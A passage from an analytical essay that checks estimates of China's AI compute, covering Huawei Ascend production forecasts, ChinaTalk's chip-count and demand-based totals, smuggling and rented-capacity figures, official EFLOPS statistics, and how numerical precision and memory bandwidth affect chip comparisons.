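| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 640,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, median | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

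The low estimates for 2025 now look wrong. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips was about a quarter of the current estimates from Epoch AI and from Patel and colleagues. McGuire called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption and said it was double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but he appears to have misread its forecast for 2026. Anyone who relied on the official number in mid-2025 would have badly underestimated Huawei's output, so Huang was right that Washington was too optimistic.

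Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that memory would be the bottleneck in 2026, but their forecast of total output was too low. Their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, and since a 950DT needs only four stacks while a 910C needs eight, CXMT has probably not exceeded their forecast. But they also expected China to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, assuming no smuggling. Huawei appears to have nearly doubled its output instead, and the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, accounts for the whole increase. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. They may yet be right about how useful the 950PR is, since Huawei designed it for one stage of inference.

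McGuire's comparison with Nvidia has held up better than the chip counts behind it. In the high case, Huawei would add 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% as much in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates just under 4% for 2026, and at most 6% within its uncertainty range. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that year, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful by its rated specifications. IFP had forecast that, without American exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. That forecast compares countries rather than companies, but the ratio is of similar size.

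Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Revenue is a rougher check, and it suggests a lower number. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Huxiu puts the price of a 950PR at about 60,000 yuan early in the year, or roughly $8,500, and Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in nearly $13 billion, without counting any 910Cs. Huawei may therefore be selling fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, charging large customers less, or earning more than it expected.

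Other evidence from autumn 2026 confirms that production is large but still too small for the Chinese market. Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", according to Huxiu. If each is the full 384-chip system, that is at least 384,000 chips in use. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that by the company's own figures Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, which supports Huang's complaint about losing the market. But Xu also said that supply fell far short of domestic demand, and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get that chip. By October, asking prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes the effect abroad.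 Huawei can hardly flood foreign markets with chips, as Huang fears it will, while it is short of them at home.

### Output in 2027 and 2028

China's output of AI chips could rise steeply once it has enough HBM, if Patel and colleagues are right. They calculated that Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the leading-edge logic SMIC could make. They also describe factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates itself, and say that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

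CXMT plans to greatly expand its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that the company's production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Better yields would add to this, since raising the share of usable memory from 25% to 50% would double the output from the same number of wafers. CXMT has moved quickly before, having brought DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, to market only a few years behind its foreign rivals.

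Huawei is also bringing forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027 and says that Huawei claims about twice the performance of the 950. Since the 960 uses the same SMIC process, most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. Larger dies would bring back the yield problem that Huawei had just reduced.

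The plan already shows signs of strain. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) reports that Huawei cut the size of its 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which an expert blamed on shortages of capacity and HBM. Shilov still describes clusters of 15,488 chips, so Huawei may just be dividing up its systems differently.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output of Ascends with Chinese HBM will grow eightfold, from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Huawei's total output will change much less. It is already 880,000 H100e in 2026, and the new Chinese memory will mostly replace the foreign stockpile as it runs out. Output could even dip in 2027 if CXMT is late.

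That projection deliberately leaves out smuggling, chips without HBM, and chips from companies other than Huawei. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, and each was twice as fast as a 950PR, they would add roughly another 750,000 H100e, though Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in Huawei's plans through 2029. The projection also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more. If those rivals used the memory equally well, Chinese HBM would support closer to 1.5 million H100e nationwide in 2028.

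Even these larger totals would be small beside Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million H100e in 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China has 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output two years earlier. But Huang's argument is about a threshold, so the absolute amount matters more than the comparison with Nvidia. Even 12 million H100e in a year would be more than four times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock in April 2026.

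## How ChinaTalk estimated China's compute

Chinese chipmakers supply only about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use. The rest comes from chips they bought legally from American companies, chips smuggled in despite the export controls, and chips they rent in data centres abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the total. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, while Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the amount of AI work it does. They didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

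In its reply to Huang, ChinaTalk gave the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million. Neither article derives the lower figure, so 2.8 million is the one to check.

### Chips bought legally and chips made in China

Zakaria multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's H100e value and added up the results. His sales figures for foreign chips and for Huawei come largely from Epoch AI.

| Chip or maker | Chips | H100e |
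|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD (two models) | 35,500 | 22,105 |
| **Legal imports** | | **about 463,000** |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
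| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,729 |
| **Chinese chips** | | **about 904,000** |

Zakaria is 90% confident that legal imports lie between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls began. The A800, H800 and H20 are easier to count because Nvidia made them for China. He left out the H200 because its sales were still held up, but this has made little difference. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025, which would add about 40,000 H100e.

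Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese total. Zakaria used the makers' rated speeds, which nobody has tested well in Huawei's case, and he didn't subtract chips that have burned out. Both choices make the total higher than the compute that works.

### Smuggled chips

There are no published sales figures for smuggled chips, so for 2024 Zakaria used an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its median was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. He counted each chip as one H100e because smugglers have an incentive to carry the best chips.

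For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with numbers that nobody knows exactly, similar to the one CNAS had used. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The analyst gives each of these inputs a range of plausible values, and the computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and multiplies them. A draw of 70 sellers with 2,000 chips each gives 140,000 chips, and a draw of 120 sellers with 5,000 each gives 600,000. Zakaria's simulation made 200,000 draws. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5%.

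Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until US prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, over a scheme to send about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The chips had left long before the charges became public, but the case led Zakaria to raise his lower bound on smuggling. That raised the median by 30%, to 312,000, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. To see how this works, take a simplified example with invented ranges. If every value from 100,000 to 380,000 is equally likely, the median is 240,000. If the lower bound rises to 244,000, the median becomes 312,000, even though the upper bound hasn't moved.

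Adding the two years gives 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. So Zakaria thinks China has smuggled in about as much compute as it has legally imported.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published later that month, has a higher median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two calculations. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gives 530,000. The other starts with sellers inside China, as CNAS did, and gives 700,000. Blending them pushes the median up because both distributions have long upper tails. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than Zakaria's largely because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which each count for much more than an H100.

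The documented cases are few. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, accounts for another 111,000. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips when it audited the company in late 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the documented total would drop to about 171,000 H100e.

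Most of the evidence since then suggests a higher figure, though. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the value of suspicious trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. These trade records also cover ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine suggests that many contained AI chips.

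Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts is the power of whole data centres, it could run about 1.1 million H100s, more than double Zakaria's estimate of 452,000. Some of those chips must have arrived in 2026, after the period he covered, but his estimate now looks low even so.

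### Chips rented abroad

The largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total is the compute that Chinese companies can use in foreign data centres. He estimates this at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He gave a range to each project he knew of. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through the American cloud company Oracle. He also gave ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. He then multiplied the result to allow for deals he hadn't found, and ran another simulation.

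In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100e per chip that is 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 such deals to reach Zakaria's estimate of a million H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is the compute that American cloud companies have left after American laboratories take their share, which is the most Chinese customers could rent. Zakaria's estimate is close to the bottom of that range.

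He may have counted some chips twice. If he counted a Malaysian data centre's servers as rented compute, but someone had shipped them on to China, he could also have counted their chips as smuggled. Megaspeed's missing chips show how this could happen.

Zakaria thinks Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems to be a mistake, because only the chips need fast links to each other, and the engineers who start the run can be on another continent. A reader replied that distance shouldn't prevent training, and that rules against exporting Chinese users' data are a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Combining chips scattered over dozens of sites is much harder than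 using one distant data centre, so the million H100e isn't one pool for a single developer.

More than a third of the 2.8 million H100e was therefore outside China, leaving about 1.8 million inside. The location matters because Huang said the capacity was available "in China". Chinese companies can lose access to the compute abroad if a government changes the rules, as the United States did for rented compute in November 2026, although many customers have contracts of five to seven years.

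### The total and its range

The four medians add up to 2.85 million H100e, and Zakaria gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Those limits are the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far too high, or all far too low. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. They are probably not fully independent, since an analyst who underestimates hidden smuggling may also underestimate hidden rentals. But if the ranges for the separate parts are sound, the true 90% range is likely to be narrower than the published one.

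### Working back from demand

Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. China's AI services need 237,000 H100e running continuously for inference.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only 55% of the time, so this work requires 237,000 / 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at a given moment, so the stock is 558,000 / 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

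The largest item in the first step is AI that businesses build into their own software, at about 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from an OpenAI report that about 200 of its business customers each used more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens, which would take about 41,000 H100e running all year at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. He then added estimates for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, based largely on intuition, and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. His 50,000 implies about 125,000 for the United States, of which only a third comes from the OpenAI figures. He thinks the Chinese number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

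Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for Douyin, add 30,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial uses add 45,000, the number Corvino is least confident about.

His estimate for casual users doesn't fit with his other figures. He says that serving 300 million of them about 1,000 tokens a day each takes about 1,000 H100e, but at the rate he used for businesses, it would take more than 15,000. Either he assumed that casual users get much smaller models or he made a mistake. Using the business rate would raise total inference demand by only 6%, so it hardly affects the result.

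For training, Corvino began with the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised this by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. He then estimated how many runs of various sizes China's developers carry out each year, added failed runs and experiments, and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours, or about 71 times his adjusted V3 figure. If each training chip works for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the total requires about 128,000 chips.

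### The 20% assumption

The steps so far give 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the stock is in use, which makes the final estimate five times larger. He based the 20% on conversations and on the range others have proposed, which he gives as 10% to 30%.

He also seems to count idle time twice. He defines whole-fleet utilisation as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e he divides by 20% already include idle chips. He added idle inference chips when he divided by 55%, and the training chips are idle for eight months of the year. On average, about 280,000 H100e are in use, 237,000 for inference and about 43,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half of his answer.

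| Share of stock in use | Corvino's method | Counting only busy chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

His method works if 20% means the share of chips that companies have put into regular service, with the rest in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. But then his evidence doesn't support the figure, because it concerns chips operating at a given moment. Under his stated definition, he could reach 2.8 million only by using the lowest utilisation he considers plausible.

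Corvino acknowledges that the result is sensitive to whole-fleet utilisation, and says that a change of one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the range from 10% to 30%, across which the total falls by 3.72 million. The effect is larger at low utilisation because the calculation divides by utilisation. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 507,000, while going from 20% to 21% lowers it by about 133,000.

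His scenarios for the end of 2026 are another reason to doubt a fixed 20%. If inference demand grows fivefold in a year, which he says is roughly the global trend, his method implies a Chinese stock of about 11 million H100e. Nobody was going to supply the extra 8 million in that time, since Huawei's expected output for the year is under 0.9 million. Companies would instead use their existing chips more. On Corvino's figures, China's existing stock could handle five times the inference if the share in service rose to about 80%. Because the stock doesn't simply follow demand, it is risky to infer its size from demand.

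### How much the agreement is worth

Zakaria and Corvino took reasonable care to keep their work separate. ChinaTalk presents the match between their estimates as a sign that they may be roughly right, but allows that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The match is weak confirmation, because Corvino's method could have produced any count from 1.9 to 5.6 million chips, depending on the utilisation he assumed, which he could estimate only roughly. If Zakaria had counted 4 million chips, a utilisation of 14% would have matched his count.

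It is also hard to know what share of a country's chips is in use without already knowing how many chips it has. An analyst can extrapolate from particular data centres, but China's data centres differ widely. Corvino's article is more useful for setting a lower bound. If his estimates of the computing work are about right, China needs at least half a million H100e to do it. The case for 2.8 million H100e depends on Zakaria's count.

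### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has a much lower figure. At the end of 2025, it says, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the same world total of about 20 million. Most of the difference comes from what they count. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, and its data cover no Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. Adding the missing parts to Zakaria's figures one at a time closes the gap:

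| What is included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips as well | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips as well | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad as well | 2.85 million | 14% |

The close match in the first row isn't independent evidence, because Zakaria took most of those numbers from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer database that provides a better test. The database, updated on 12 November 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. By its estimates, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese share is close to the 9% in the third row, which also covers only chips inside China. The methods differ, since customs records can pick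 up some chips that a seller's accounts assign to another country.

Shares are a better guide than totals here because the totals go out of date within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the TPUs it makes with Google, more than the total Zakaria counted inside China in April.

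### The official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops (EFLOPS), each equal to 10^18 operations per second. China had 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to industry ministry statistics reported in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026) gives 1,590 for the end of 2025, from a National Data Administration report. The ministry's figure for the end of March 2026 was 1,882 (*China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026). By the end of September 2026, the total had reached 2,592, 146% more than a year earlier (*我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 周 and 赵, 2026).

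Converting these totals to H100e requires knowing the number format. Chinese statistics for "intelligent computing power" normally use 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, so one exaflop is about 1,010 H100e. The figure for March 2026 then comes to about 1.9 million H100e, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If the government used 8-bit speeds, the figure would be half that, about 950,000, which is less than Zakaria's count of legal imports and Huawei's chips alone.

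The growth in the series is hard to explain by new chips. A 146% increase to 2,592 exaflops implies about 1,054 at the end of September 2025. Reaching 1,590 by December would have meant adding about 540,000 H100e in three months, roughly as much as Huawei made in all of 2025. The December figure comes from a different agency, which may count differently. Some of the rise could also come from chips that companies had bought earlier and were only then switching on.

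The ministry's figures imply another 720,000 H100e between March and September 2026. Half of Huawei's expected output for the year would account for about 440,000 of these, and few H200s had arrived. Other Chinese chips and smuggled ones could fill the gap. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so a data centre may have no reason to hide smuggled ones from Chinese officials. The ministry may instead be counting generously. The official total supports an estimate of between one and two million H100e in the country in spring 2026, but not a more precise one.

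### One tenth, or one hundredth

Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth as much compute as the United States. The ratio depends on whose chips count as China's:

- By location, it is about one seventh, from Epoch AI's shares of 10% and 72%.
- By ownership, it is about one fourteenth or less. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, against just over 5% for all Chinese companies.
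- By access, it is about one fifth, if the 2.85 million H100e that Chinese companies could use is set against 72% of 20 million.

Patel's figure falls in the middle and is a fair summary. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, similarly forecasts that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. The ratio would rise to twelve if Washington strictly enforced controls on smuggling and rentals and withdrew the H200 licences.

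In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of America's. China would already have been over that limit if compute were measured by location, but under it if measured by ownership. His later bill dropped the cap and instead compares the chips for sale with the best chips China can make in quantity, as ChinaTalk explains.

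The hundredfold American lead that Huang claimed on the Dwarkesh Podcast is wrong by any of these measures, though the United States may have that large a lead over most other countries. The United States has about 14.4 million H100e, so a hundredfold lead would leave China with 144,000. The H20s that Nvidia itself sold to China come to more than 220,000. Huang's ratio would also undercut his main claim, because 144,000 H100e shared among all of China's AI companies would be hard to describe as abundant.

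## Why equal compute totals can hide unequal chips

Adding up chips in H100e treats a million H100e of weak chips as equal to a million H100e of strong ones. ChinaTalk disputes this in its reply to Huang with a thought experiment about two countries that each own 2 million H100e.

Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips. Roughly 300,000 are Nvidia's newest (Blackwells and Rubins), housed in a handful of purpose-built data centres. Another 600,000 are H100s and H800s, and the other 650,000 are older AI chips and general-purpose processors. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are the newest kind, and they are spread across several clusters. Another 450,000 are a mix of older Hoppers and Chinese chips such as the Ascend 910B. Close to 6.5 million are older chips suited to inference, such as the H20, or repurposed general-purpose hardware.

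ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of frontier models, that Huaweiopolis can't, and that more chips wouldn't close the gap. It attributes the gap to numerical precision, memory bandwidth and the links between chips. Precision and memory bandwidth are properties of the chip itself, so manufacturers' specifications show how much difference they make.

### Whether the two countries add up

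The table applies the conversion factors from ChinaTalk's own count of Chinese compute and treats Nvidiana's older chips as A100s, at 0.32 each.

| Group | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidiana: newest chips | 300,000 | 2.5 | 750,000 |
| Nvidiana: H100s and H800s | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 |
| Nvidiana: older chips | 650,000 | 0.32 | 205,000 |
| **Nvidiana total** | **1.55 million** | | **1.55 million** |
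| Huaweiopolis: newest chips | 50,000 | 2.5 | 125,000 |
| Huaweiopolis: Hoppers and Ascends | 450,000 | 0.34 to 1 | 150,000–450,000 |
| Huaweiopolis: H20s and similar | 6.5 million | 0.15 | 970,000 |
| **Huaweiopolis total** | **7 million** | | **1.25–1.55 million** |

Neither country reaches 2 million H100e. Nvidiana would reach it if about a quarter of its newest chips were Rubins, which Nvidia rates at 17.5 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 8.8 H100e each. Huaweiopolis would need another 3 to 5 million H20s, for a total of 10 to 12 million chips.

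The example still works despite the mistake, because the two countries fall short by similar amounts and could still be roughly equal. But it also assumes part of its conclusion. Nvidiana keeps its best chips together while Huaweiopolis scatters its own, and chip quality doesn't determine either choice. A country could just as well spread strong chips among rival companies or gather weak ones in one place.

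### Numerical precision

A chip stores each number as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Eight bits can represent 256 values, and four bits only 16. ChinaTalk describes 8-bit arithmetic as calculating numbers "to eight digits", which is wrong, since eight decimal digits would give 100 million values.

Using fewer bits per number speeds up a chip in two ways. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on the same piece of silicon, and the memory can deliver twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit numbers each second. Using fewer bits also increases rounding error, which engineers limit by rescaling each group of numbers to fit the available range and by keeping the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

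The Ascend 910C has no circuits for FP8, an 8-bit number format with a fractional part. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow converted DeepSeek's R1 model to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) instead, leaving some operations at 16 or 32 bits. Across 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service, for example 90.8% against 91.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The lack of FP8 therefore seems to matter little when the 910C runs a trained model.

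ChinaTalk is right that an 8-bit yardstick understates chips that can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. These are the peak speeds in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s):

| Chip | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | none | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | none | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.8 |
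| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | none | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

The B200 and B300 have the same H100e score, although the B300 is 50% faster at 4 bits. If a job can run entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 does nearly seven times as many operations per second as an H100 does at 8 bits. The score also does not reflect a Chinese improvement. Huawei's 950 doubles its speed at 4 bits, which brings it level with the H100's 8-bit speed. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950 at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits. Switching to 4 bits therefore widens Nvidia's lead by half, even though it triples the B300's own speed.

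Developers also have to be able to use the extra speed. ChinaTalk writes that newer models are being trained at FP4, but names none. In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained that way. OpenAI's GPT-OSS stores some numbers in 4 bits but mixes them with longer ones, so a Blackwell has to calculate with its slower 8-bit circuits. IFP also noted that Google and Anthropic relied on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which didn't support 4-bit training. The 8-bit comparison is therefore probably fairer for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced four months later. That may change, because Nvidia has trained a small model with 12 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality.

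Older chips can get part of the benefit in inference. A Hopper can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits before multiplying them. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but it halves the number of bytes the chip has to read from memory, and the speed of those reads is usually what limits text generation.

The choice of 8-bit format can also distort compute totals. ChinaTalk says most studies compare chips by their INT8 speed, but the standard definition of H100e uses peak speed in either INT8 or FP8. Nvidia has almost dropped INT8 from its newest chips, and a Rubin performs only 250 trillion INT8 operations a second. A count based on INT8 alone would rate it at 0.13 H100e, below the H20.

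### Memory bandwidth and the roofline

Engineers estimate how much slow memory holds a chip back with a formula called the roofline model, after the shape of its graph:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a chip does with each byte it reads from memory. When this number is high, the arithmetic circuits limit the chip's speed, and when it is low, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

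Generating text is an extreme example of a chip waiting for data. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. A hypothetical model with 64 billion parameters, all used for every token and stored at 8 bits, requires the chip to read 64 gigabytes (GB) per token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs two operations per byte. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the Ascend 910C's memory bandwidth as 3.2 TB/s. At that bandwidth, the chip can reach 3.2 × 2 = 6.4 TFLOP/s, or 0.4% of its peak, and produce 3,200 / 64 = 50 tokens a second.

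The H200's memory delivers 4.8 TB/s, enough to produce 75 tokens a second, and the B200's delivers 8 TB/s, enough for 125. Both also use about half a percent of their arithmetic speed or less, so nearly all the FLOP/s counted in an H100e total would go unused on all three chips.

Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's text, so with 32 users it does 64 operations per byte it reads. The 910C reaches its peak speed at about 234 users, the H200 at 206 and the B200 at 281. The table shows total tokens per second on one chip, with the H100 and H20 for comparison.

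| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 1 user | 32 users | 256 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 50 | 1,600 | 11,700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 75 | 2,400 | 15,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 | 125 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 52 | 1,700 | 13,400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 63 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

Real systems fall well short of these ceilings. A chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation from memory. Each record serves only one user, so memory speed still limits the chip in long conversations, even when it serves a large group. Larger groups also slow each user's responses. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, a 910C serving 8 users at a time produced 538 tokens a second in total, or about 67 for each user. With 96 users, the total rose to 1,943, but each user got only about 20.

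Memory size also matters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. Holding them takes at least nine H100s with 80 GB each, six 910Cs with 128 GB or four B200s with 180 GB. ChinaTalk is right that a weaker chip generally has to pass more data to other chips, though the 910C has more memory than the H100.

### How the Ascend compares in use

The 910C's specifications are closer to those of Nvidia's Hopper chips than ChinaTalk's description suggests. It has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth and 76% of its 8-bit speed. The B200 has three times the 910C's arithmetic speed but only 2.5 times its bandwidth, so an H100e total slightly understates the 910C's capacity to generate text.

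Huawei's tests support the same conclusion. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 and got 1,943 tokens a second from each 910C. They compare this with published results for the same model on Nvidia chips, which were 1,850 for the H800s in DeepSeek's own service, 2,325 for H800s in a DeepSeek test and 2,172 for H100s. The 910C's output was therefore between 84% and 105% of that of the Nvidia chips. It also came close to the H100 in processing prompts, at 5,655 tokens a second against 6,288.

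Huawei had a strong incentive to tune its own system well, and its 910Cs served 96 users per chip, while the H100s and the chips in the DeepSeek test served 128. The Nvidia results also came from other teams, using software that has kept improving since. Blablová and Rahman cite a much lower result from DeepSeek, which found that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. ChinaTalk's conversion factor of 0.77 lies between the two results and is a reasonable guess for a chip that few outsiders have tested.

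The 910B is weaker, and its rating is less certain. ChinaTalk uses 0.34 H100e, but Blablová and Rahman list 376 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, which would make it 0.38 H100e, since an H100 does 989 TFLOP/s. For serving users, the 910B's bigger handicap is its memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, less than half the H100's.

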